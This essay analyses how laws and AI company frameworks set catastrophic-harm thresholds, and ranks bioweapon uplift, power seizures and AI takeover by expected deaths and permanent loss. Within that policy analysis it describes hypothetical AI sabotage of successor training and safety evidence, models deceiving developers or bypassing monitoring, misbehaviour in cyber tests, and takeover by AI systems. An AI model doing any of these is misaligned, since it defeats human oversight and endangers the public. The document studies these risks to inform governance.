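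Vermeer and colleagues couldn't describe a scenario that would definitely cause extinction, but they couldn't rule one out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns than AI doom. Vermeer's team examined whether any weapon could kill everyone, so their work doesn't contradict that of Brent and McKelvey, also writing for RAND, who were concerned with how many people could make a biological weapon.

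Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects to the RAND study on the grounds that an AI system that had already taken control could hunt survivors for as long as it liked. That is right if humans have already lost control for good, but civilization's course would then have changed permanently before most of the deaths, and perhaps even if those deaths never happened. The RAND study is more informative about attacks on a world that can still fight back.

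### Cyberattacks, nuclear war and AI acting on its own

Cyberattacks have rarely killed anyone directly. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. Longer failures can be deadly. Texas counted 246 deaths in 2021 after a winter storm caused days of blackouts. AI is making attackers faster. In one operation that Anthropic disrupted, a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. The group stole information and, as far as the company reports, killed nobody. Dozens to thousands of deaths seem plausible if an attack shut down hospitals, water or power in a large region. Killing hundreds of millions of people would require failures in many countries at once that repair crews and operators could not fix before food and fuel ran out.

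Nuclear war could kill far more people with weapons that already exist, and in the larger wars that Lili Xia's team modeled, the famine afterwards threatens billions. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke note in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that uncontrolled global war is one of the oldest scenarios for the ruin of whole societies. AI could contribute to a nuclear war by producing a false warning, leaving leaders less time to decide, or making one side fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. AI would mainly change the chance of a war, while the arsenals, the targets and the weather afterwards would determine how many people it killed.

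The possible death toll is most uncertain for attacks by AI systems themselves. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2 percent chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. Both figures include deaths from people's misuse of AI. A system that people could shut down after its first attack might kill about as many people as an industrial accident or a small war. If they couldn't shut it down, it could keep attacking and kill anywhere from a few thousand people to everyone alive. A power law fitted to epidemics or wars would be a poor guide to that range, because those disasters end when the disease runs out of people to infect or the armies stop fighting.

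## How laws and AI companies set their harm thresholds

Lawmakers and AI companies have chosen very different levels of harm at which a risk counts as catastrophic or severe. Two American states set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic" for harms such as threats to humanity's existence.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident involving an AI model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Large developers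 have to publish how they assess these risks and report serious safety incidents, but the law doesn't forbid them from releasing a model that poses such a risk. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the enacted version uses California's figures.

OpenAI's threshold is much higher. The 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which the company says it will rewrite, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets further conditions. The harm must be impossible at that scale or cost without advanced AI, and it must be either felt immediately or impossible to remedy. For biological weapons, the framework separates models that help novices make known agents from models that help experts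 develop highly dangerous new ones.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its thresholds by what a model can do and gives no number for the amount of harm. For example, a model reaches one threshold if it can help people with limited resources enough to add expected harm at a "severe scale".

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also gives no death toll for the "systemic risks" it covers. It lists several features that can make a risk systemic, including difficulty of reversal, speed and the tendency to set off further harm. Reversibility also affects its reporting deadlines. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten to report a death.

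| Instrument | Deaths or injuries | Money | Novelty | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | Over $1 billion in property damage | Not considered | Not considered |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 50 | Over $1 billion | Not considered | Not considered |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm must be new; novel weapons have a higher threshold | Harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy |
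| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No number | No number | Not in the definition | Not in the definition |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | No number | No number | Risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models | One of several features |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No number, but COVID-19 is the benchmark for novel weapons | No number | Separate threshold for novel weapons | Part of the threshold for sabotage |

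These thresholds are all far below the scale of events that might change civilization's course. One percent of humanity is about 1.7 million times California's threshold. The September 11 attacks would have met both California's and OpenAI's definitions if an AI model had contributed in the required way. The 2001 anthrax letters, with 22 casualties, would have fallen short of California's threshold.

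### What Anthropic means by catastrophic

Anthropic's policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing the risks of its own models. According to a footnote, "catastrophic risk" refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately uses the term in this plain sense and addresses California's definition, which starts at 51 casualties, in separate compliance documents.

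The policy sets thresholds for four dangers. The first two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use one that has serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The threshold for novel weapons concerns better-equipped groups, with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce expertise such a group would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred world-leading specialists. The threshold covers weapons that could cause events "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19, which killed at least 15 million people. That is at least 300,000 times California's threshold, but still well under 1 percent of humanity.

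Anthropic's record of policy changes says the company revised this threshold in May 2026 to better match the danger it was concerned about. In February, the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new one requires less damage but requires the model to do more. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, fell below the new threshold, although without safeguards it "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold depends on how destructive the resulting weapons could be.

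A third threshold in the policy covers sabotage by AI systems that organizations rely on heavily, if it leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". A model might, for example, manipulate how a company trains the next model, or tamper with evidence about whether that model is safe. Sabotage could meet this threshold without killing anyone, because the threshold depends on the odds of a later catastrophe rather than on damage. Anthropic adds that sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible, since people who found it could usually correct it.

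The last threshold is for models that automate research so well that they threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic tests mainly for the automation of AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation.

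Doubling the speed means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. At double speed, one year would bring an 81-fold (9²) improvement.

### How bad and how likely

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 describes the possible damage and likelihood of each danger, then rates the risk from the company's models at the time.

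| Danger | Possible damage | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI | Raises the chance of a transformative catastrophe by half or more | Very unlikely if people check the work closely; highly plausible if models work like senior staff with little oversight | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Major and enduring shifts in the global balance of power | No agreed figure; at least plausible once AI can automate nearly all research in key fields | Very low |
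| Known chemical or biological weapons | Deaths, social disruption and economic losses | Past attacks rare, with limited casualties; AI could materially raise the chance | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Possibly worse than any past pandemic | Highly unlikely, because several unlikely steps must all happen | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's discussion of automated research matters most to the question of permanence. It wrote that the value at stake there "could be a multiple of what's at stake" in the other three cases. Its example was an authoritarian regime that gains a self-reinforcing lead in AI and uses it to wage war and watch its citizens. It also warned that AI systems with dangerous goals might use new technology to take control of civilization entirely. The authoritarian example closely resembles the lock-in that MacAskill describes,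 and it does not depend on a particular number of deaths.

Anthropic didn't say how large the multiple might be or what units it was using. If the multiple were five, automated research would carry the same expected loss as a biological catastrophe that was five times as likely. Outsiders therefore can't check this judgment about priorities, though it is unusually explicit for a company document. Anthropic gave automated research the lowest rating of the four because it thought its models were still far from able to do the work, not because of the size of the stakes.

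Anthropic's corresponding passages on biological weapons don't mention lasting change. For known weapons, the company noted that pathogens have caused some of the worst catastrophes in history. It used COVID-19 to illustrate the economic damage, quoting an International Monetary Fund estimate of $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025. That is 28,000 times California's threshold, but world output had passed its 2019 level by 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic wrote that deliberate engineering could make the damage worse than anything seen so far, but it didn't discuss whether civilization would recover.

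The company gave other reasons for focusing on pathogens. Defenses against them are hard to build, and an attack might come without warning. Causing a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably require many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities time to notice. Nuclear and radiological weapons depend more on materials than on knowledge, so AI would help less.

The harm from sabotage can be measured by how much more likely it makes a catastrophe. If undetected sabotage raises the chance of a transformative catastrophe from 2 percent to 3 percent, it increases the expected loss by half. Anthropic used the same reasoning to conclude that the stakes of sabotage were nearly as great as those of the catastrophes it could make more likely. This is a sensible way to count an event that kills nobody, but none of the numerical thresholds includes this kind of harm.

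### The ratings in August

Anthropic published another *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August, covering its models up to mid-July. It raised its rating for the risk from misaligned AI, previously called sabotage, from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the change to a series of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it was less certain.

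Anthropic corrected its February rating for biological weapons from very low to low after discovering a mistake. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with such weapons didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. The roughly 50,000 people with access together produced 133 million exchanges. A review found no clearly concerning misuse, but The Next Web reports that the discovery made Anthropic think similar gaps were more likely.

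Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed commentary on the August document, reports that Anthropic also rated the risk from automated research as low, with less confidence than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already objected to the February rating of "very low". After seeing some unpublished material, it concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported that rating.

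These ratings rose because of doubts about safeguards, tests and model behavior. The August report did, however, give a rough estimate of the damage novel weapons could cause. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic expected at least ten times the damage of COVID-19 but considered human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. If deaths rose in proportion, ten times COVID-19 would mean 150 to 270 million deaths, or about 2 to 3 percent of humanity.

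Anthropic also estimated the probability by multiplying the chances of three steps. It gave each threat actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing a weapon much worse than COVID-19, and each successful weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance of use within a decade. The product is between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. Mowshowitz gives an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is ten times as high at both ends and would fit about ten actors.

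Mowshowitz thinks several of these numbers are too low. States have run secret weapons programs before, and a state that expected to succeed would be much more likely to try. Accidental release would also count as use. His criticism seems fair, because the steps aren't independent. An AI system that made success more likely would also make an attempt more attractive. Even without an increase, the high estimate of 1 in 50 per decade is large for an event that could kill more than 150 million people.

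The August report described a possibility far more extreme than the policy's threshold for automated research. Anthropic was most concerned about AI improving AI so quickly that a single year brought a thousandfold to ten-billionfold improvement, measured in the same way as the 81-fold example. It described a doubling of the speed of progress as a possible early warning, not as evidence that the danger had arrived.

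Anthropic has since concluded that it has met this early-warning threshold. In a securities filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it based the decision on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. This is the first of the four dangers to reach an officially recognized warning level since the August report, and Anthropic considers its stakes the largest of the four.

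Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop development. The company has promised that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay development until it has a strong safety argument. It separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, because a careful company acting alone could fall behind less careful ones. That concern is reasonable, but it means that a danger could meet the threshold and still not be prevented.

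### Recoverable and permanent catastrophes

None of these thresholds depends on whether civilization would recover. Several refer to reversibility, but in narrower senses. OpenAI's condition can be met either by harm that people feel immediately or by harm they can't remedy, so a disaster followed by complete recovery can still qualify. Under the EU code, the loss of a power station in one country could count as irreversible disruption. Anthropic's sabotage threshold is closer because it concerns a lasting increase in the odds of a later catastrophe, but civilization could recover from that catastrophe.

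Financial losses are an especially poor guide to whether harm is permanent. The insurer Parametrix estimated that a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike cost large American companies more than $5 billion in July 2024, but most of their systems were working again within days. A small group that used AI to take over a government might destroy very little property, but its rule could last for generations.

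Deaths are better evidence, because a very large toll makes collapse more plausible. But a threshold of 50 puts an attack with 51 victims in the same class as one with 5 billion. A developer would have to describe and manage the risk of either, and the law gives no reason to spend more on the second. California also requires the harm to come from a single incident, so a long series of attacks killing 40 people each might never count.

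Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for American legislation, recommends that governments concentrate on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose them because the harm would be "severe, difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term. But the framework recommends defining catastrophic risk as California does, by deaths, injuries and damage, so the legal definition would not include reversibility.

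### Should the legal thresholds be this low?

A low threshold has good practical reasons behind it. A court can count 50 casualties, but nobody can measure the chance that an event will change the next thousand years. Developers need to know in advance whether a duty applies to them, and vague definitions can lead to years of litigation. A government also has to be able to enforce its rules. It can fine a company after an attack that kills 100 people, but there might be no court left to impose a fine after a catastrophe that destroyed most states.

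Small events can also give warning of larger ones. If death tolls followed a power law down to 50, with the exponent of about 0.6 estimated for past epidemics, there would be roughly 5,400 events with more than 50 deaths for every one that killed at least 1 percent of humanity. A regulator who waited for the larger kind would have almost nothing to learn from. The ratio is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from epidemics that killed far more than 50 people, but it would have to be too high by a factor of thousands to change the conclusion.

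A low threshold still covers the worst cases. A developer that has to assess whether its model could help someone kill more than 50 people with a pathogen must also consider pathogens that could kill 50 million. Many precautions, such as filters on dangerous requests and protection against theft, reduce both risks. California's law also limits which causes of harm count, so it doesn't cover every plane crash or factory fire in which someone had used AI.

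Critics can reply that a company with a limited safety budget will concentrate on the incidents it is most likely to have to report. Those would mostly be small, and preventing them may do little to prevent the rare, very large ones. Small incidents also give useful warning of large ones only if the two are similar. Anthropic treats biological attacks as a danger to prevent in advance because they may give few early signs. An AI system that waited to act against people until it could succeed might give no early signs at all.

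The more serious weakness is that a casualty threshold doesn't account for changes in power. An AI-assisted coup that killed 20 people would fall below California's threshold, and so would the assassination in Sarajevo. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because some of the worst outcomes might cause no deaths until long after they had become irreversible.

The low thresholds therefore make sense for duties to publish and report, where including a minor incident adds little burden. They are much less useful for deciding which dangers deserve the most money or when a company should stop. For those decisions, a regulator would need at least a rough estimate of how long the damage could last, even one too uncertain to put into a statute.

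Laws can also require developers to report incidents before anyone has died. Anthropic proposes that developers report within 15 days if a model is stolen or seriously deceives its own developer outside a test, even if nobody has been hurt. This would catch some forms of sabotage early enough to correct them. It would do nothing about a government or company that used AI to take power if the systems worked as their owners intended.

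## How each view ranks bioweapon uplift against other mass harms

A government or an AI company needs probabilities as well as casualty thresholds to decide which danger to work on first. Nobody has good probabilities for most of these events, so the example below uses invented numbers for five scenarios to show which inputs determine the ranking. Two of the scenarios are pandemics, which represent bioweapon uplift.

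### Expected deaths

Each probability covers the next ten years and counts only events that would not have happened without AI. In the seizure of power, a small group uses AI to take control of a leading country and then dominate other countries. In the takeover, AI systems gain control of the world themselves. One takeover in five kills everyone and the rest kill almost nobody, so the average is 1.66 billion deaths per takeover.

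| Scenario | Chance in ten years | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack killing thousands | 10% | 5,000 | 500 |
| Pandemic of COVID-19 scale | 1% | 20 million | 200,000 |
| Pandemic killing 10 percent of humanity | 0.1% | 830 million | 830,000 |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Takeover by AI systems | 0.2% | 1.66 billion on average | 3.3 million |

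Bioweapon uplift ranks first among the dangers from people misusing AI, with just over a million expected deaths from the two pandemics, but AI takeover ranks first overall. That result depends on the guess that takeover has a 0.2 percent chance. If the chance were below about 0.06 percent, the pandemics would rank first. Someone who thinks AI systems are still far from being able to take over the world could easily put the chance that low for the next few years.

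Published estimates are higher for both dangers. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites Metaculus forecasts that imply a 7.6 percent chance of an engineered pathogen cutting the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100. It also cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century. Each works out at roughly 1 percent a decade. With those probabilities and the same assumption about how many takeovers kill everyone, takeover would cause twice as many expected deaths as engineered pandemics if each pandemic killed a tenth of humanity. Pandemics would cause more expected deaths than takeover if they killed more than a fifth of humanity on average.

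### Expected permanent loss

The expected permanent loss from a scenario is its probability, times the probability of non-recovery, times the share of the future's value lost without recovery. For a seizure of power or a takeover, non-recovery means people never regain control. Each cell below shows the non-recovery probability times the share lost, then the expected loss in millionths of the future's value.

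| Scenario | Only near-extinction matters | Hundreds of millions of deaths could be enough | Politics and timing matter more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack killing thousands | 0 | 0 | 1% × 5%: 50 |
| Pandemic of COVID-19 scale | 0 | 0.02% × 100%: 2 | 2% × 5%: 10 |
| Pandemic killing 10 percent | 0.1% × 100%: 1 | 2% × 100%: 20 | 10% × 20%: 20 |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | 0.01% × 50%: 0.25 | 0.5% × 50%: 12.5 | 20% × 50%: 500 |
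| Takeover by AI systems | 20% × 100%: 400 | 50% × 100%: 1,000 | 80% × 100%: 1,600 |

On the near-extinction view, only the takeovers that kill everyone count, which is why that cell uses 20 percent. On the politics-and-timing view, the attack that kills thousands has a 1 percent chance of leading to permanent surveillance that makes the future 5 percent less valuable. The resulting ranks are:

| Scenario | Expected deaths | Near-extinction | Hundreds of millions | Politics and timing |
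|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI systems | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pandemic killing 10 percent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pandemic of COVID-19 scale | 3 | Joint last | 4 | 5 |
| Attack killing thousands | 4 | Joint last | 5 | 3 |
| AI-assisted seizure of power | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Takeover ranks first on every view, and the larger pandemic always ranks above the smaller one. Most of the other rankings depend on the view. The seizure of power ranks last by deaths but second on the politics-and-timing view, where its expected loss is 25 times that of the larger pandemic.

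### Which inputs flip the ranking

The larger pandemic's expected loss is 20 millionths on both the second and third views, but it drops from second place to fourth because the expected losses from the seizure of power and the small attack are higher on the third view. The decisive input is the chance that a seizure of power becomes permanent, which is 0.5 percent on the second view and 20 percent on the third. The seizure of power overtakes the larger pandemic once that chance passes 0.8 percent. The small attack overtakes the larger pandemic once its chance of a permanent political effect passes 0.4 percent, because it is a hundred times as likely as the pandemic.

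Few people are certain which view is right, so the views can be weighted and averaged. If all three get equal weight, the seizure of power has an expected loss of 171 millionths and the larger pandemic has an expected loss of 14 millionths. If only the second and third views are considered, the seizure of power ranks higher once the third gets a weight of just 2 percent. A view with very high stakes can dominate the average even if it is probably wrong, so the 20 percent needs more scrutiny than any other number in the example.

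The pandemic's rank also depends on how likely it is to kill far more than the tenth of humanity assumed in the example. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' forecasts implied that about 1 in 80 engineered pandemics that killed at least a tenth of humanity would kill everyone, and biorisk experts' forecasts implied about 1 in 3. A survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, which Shulman and Thornley cite, falls in between, at about 1 in 5. Its median answers were a 10 percent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a billion people before 2100 and a 2 percent chance that one would cause extinction.

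On the near-extinction view, the superforecasters' ratio would raise the pandemic's loss from 1 millionth to about 13 millionths, and the experts' ratio would raise it to about 330 millionths, close to the 400 millionths for takeover. The experts' estimate of a 1 percent chance of extinction by 2100 would raise it to about 1,300 millionths and rank the pandemic first. This doesn't show that the experts rank pandemics above takeover, though, since they might also think takeover is much likelier than 0.2 percent.

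Takeover can also rank lower for a philosophical reason. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers and rejects the position that the effects of every event except the end of human-originating civilization eventually fade. Someone who held this position would have no long-run reason to work on AI alignment, because a civilization of AI systems would carry on even if it had killed all the humans. On this strict version of the near-extinction view, takeover's expected loss is close to zero and the larger pandemic ranks first. Many people would reject that ranking because they see no value in continuing civilization under the AI systems that killed humanity.

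The same essay proposes concentrating on "grand challenges", events for which the decisions surrounding them change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. In the example, only takeover reaches that level, and only on the second and third views. A pandemic that killed 830 million people would fall short by a factor of at least 50 on every view.

### The case that doesn't need permanence

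That pandemic would still be the worst disaster in history, and governments have good reasons to prevent it even if they ignore the distant future. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley make this case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

Ord estimates the chance of a catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from full-scale nuclear war. Together these give a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe, or about 1.85 percent a decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, an average American would have about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

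Shulman and Thornley then consider a ten-year package of measures costing less than $400 billion. It includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war and research on AI safety. They estimate that the package would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

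- Multiplying 0.1 points by five-ninths reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
- Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the discount rate is 7 percent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

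The benefit exceeds the cost even on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. With the department's main value of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3 percent, the ratio exceeds 20. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, so the result depends very little on future generations.

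The paper's weakest number is its estimate that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The paper supports this by asking readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand, which restates the claim without giving much evidence for it. On the most cautious assumptions, the package's benefits no longer cover its cost if the reduction is less than 0.062 points. The paper's 17 percent is also too high as an estimate of mass death, because Ord's figure for AI includes catastrophes in which people permanently lose control but survive.

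Their argument about smaller pandemics is stronger, and it doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost. If pandemics this bad come about once a century, that reduction is a fifth of the risk, which seems achievable.

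The package also shows why a ranking of dangers is a poor guide to budgets. Shulman and Thornley itemize roughly $320 billion, of which about $300 billion would go to biological defenses and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Yet Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is more than three times as high as his estimate for engineered pandemics. Biological defenses get the larger share because vaccines and a national monitoring network cost more than research.

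Shulman and Thornley expect a policy based on saving lives now to reduce existential risk by almost as much as one built around future generations, because the best measures for saving lives now are often the best for the long run too. One exception is refuges where a few people could survive and rebuild, which would save too few people alive today to justify their cost on that basis alone. They suggest funding refuges according to how much citizens value the future for moral reasons. At $5 per American, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

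Nuclear war is another exception. Ord gives full-scale nuclear war a 5 percent chance over a century but puts the existential risk from it at 0.1 percent. By these estimates, nuclear war ranks above engineered pandemics as a cause of mass death but far below them as a cause of permanent loss.

Counting deaths works much less well for the seizure of power. At $7 million per death, its five expected deaths would justify spending only $35 million to remove the risk completely. Economists would also have to put a price on political freedom.

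### Objections to ranking by permanence

A ranking like this can look far more exact than it is. Comparing two scenarios takes six inputs, three for each. If each input is typically wrong by a factor of ten and the errors are independent, the ratio between the scenarios will typically be wrong by a factor of about 280. Takeover's 400-fold lead over the larger pandemic on the near-extinction view could withstand an error that size, but the seizure of power's 25-fold lead over the same pandemic on the politics-and-timing view could not. The inputs are also too uncertain to establish which scenario ranks second and which ranks third on the middle view.

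Shulman and Thornley reply to a similar worry that estimates often don't need to be accurate, because a decision may depend only on whether a risk exceeds some low value. This reply works well for deciding whether to spend more on pandemics, but poorly for deciding whether pandemics or seizures of power deserve more, because small adjustments to the estimates can change the answer. Leaving out the numbers wouldn't solve this, since any budget favors some dangers over others. But the uncertainty is a strong reason to fund work on several dangers and to publish ranges.

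Another objection, a moral one, is that giving 830 million deaths a low rank because civilization would recover seems to treat the victims as unimportant. The low rank would be wrong if it counted only permanent loss, but the calculation doesn't require that. On the near-extinction view, the larger pandemic would, in expectation, kill 830,000 people and remove a millionth of the future's value. The loss of future value is greater only if the whole future is worth more than 830 billion lives, or a hundred times today's population. On the middle view, the threshold is about 42 billion lives. People who value the future below the threshold for their view should put more weight on the deaths.

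Shulman and Thornley also doubt that a democracy could keep a policy that gave future generations overwhelming weight, because it would require cuts to things like pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk. But public opinion about extinction can change. In the survey about Parfit's comparison, the share who judged extinction uniquely bad rose from 23 percent to 50 percent among people asked to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 percent among those told to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

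The table also treats the scenarios as separate, although one disaster can make another more likely. Shulman and Thornley, following Ord, call nuclear war an existential risk factor because even a war that civilization survived would leave it more vulnerable to other catastrophes. A pandemic might do the same by weakening governments or speeding up an AI arms race.

Suppose a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would raise Ord's 10 percent risk from AI to 11 percent. Such a pandemic has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, so the extra point adds 10 millionths to its expected loss, ten times its direct loss on the near-extinction view. A pandemic of COVID-19 scale is ten times as likely, so it would add just as much if it raised the risk from AI by only a tenth of a point. That would move the COVID-scale pandemic from joint last to third. These increases are guesses, and a disaster that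 made governments more careful could lower later risks. Still, the indirect effects could easily be larger than the direct ones, so this objection seriously weakens any ranking that leaves them out.

Finally, people fund safeguards, and one safeguard can reduce several risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the same standard of security for models that reach its "High" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Protecting a model against theft keeps it from both terrorists and people planning a coup. A safeguard that reduced the risk from each of the five scenarios by a tenth would prevent about 435,000 expected deaths, while one that only halved the risk from the two pandemics would prevent 515,000. On the middle view, however, the broader safeguard would prevent about nine times as much permanent loss.

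One safeguard can also make another less valuable. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10 percent chance of infecting more than a thousand people, and an outbreak that large has a 10 percent chance of becoming an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first probability, and pathogen monitoring would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point. A funder therefore has to compare combinations of safeguards, and ranking dangers by importance isn't enough to do that.

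### What a risk assessment could report

These objections suggest that an assessment should avoid a single score. It could instead give separate ranges for expected deaths, reversibility and the effect on later risks. Readers who disagree about the value of the future could then use the same assessment to reach their own rankings.

The EU code of practice covers reversibility and chain reactions only when developers identify which risks are systemic. When they later estimate each risk, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires only its probability and severity, and one suggested format is a percentage multiplied by damage in euros. A developer could count permanence as part of severity, but doesn't have to. The simplest reform would be to require developers to include their earlier findings on reversibility and chain reactions in the final estimate.

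The chapter also treats scenarios unequally. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power appears only among the examples they consider when looking for further risks. A developer could therefore assess bioweapon uplift thoroughly and conclude that it had no systemic risk from a seizure of power to report.

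OpenAI's framework does not score irreversibility separately, but it recognizes one effect on later risks. A model that could bypass OpenAI's monitoring and act on its own for long periods might compromise the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. This danger is no longer remote, because OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI is preparing a new framework, where it could add a separate score for irreversibility.

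Reversibility would be easier to estimate over fixed periods than over all future time. An assessor could estimate the chance that people would fail to undo the harm within 10 years and within 100, and name who could undo it. For a pandemic, these might be hospitals, vaccine makers and surviving governments. For a seizure of power, they might be courts, soldiers who refuse orders or foreign states, and the assessor would have to explain whether AI could remove each of them. Researchers could check the ten-year estimates against past epidemics and coups, which they can't do for a claim about the next million years.
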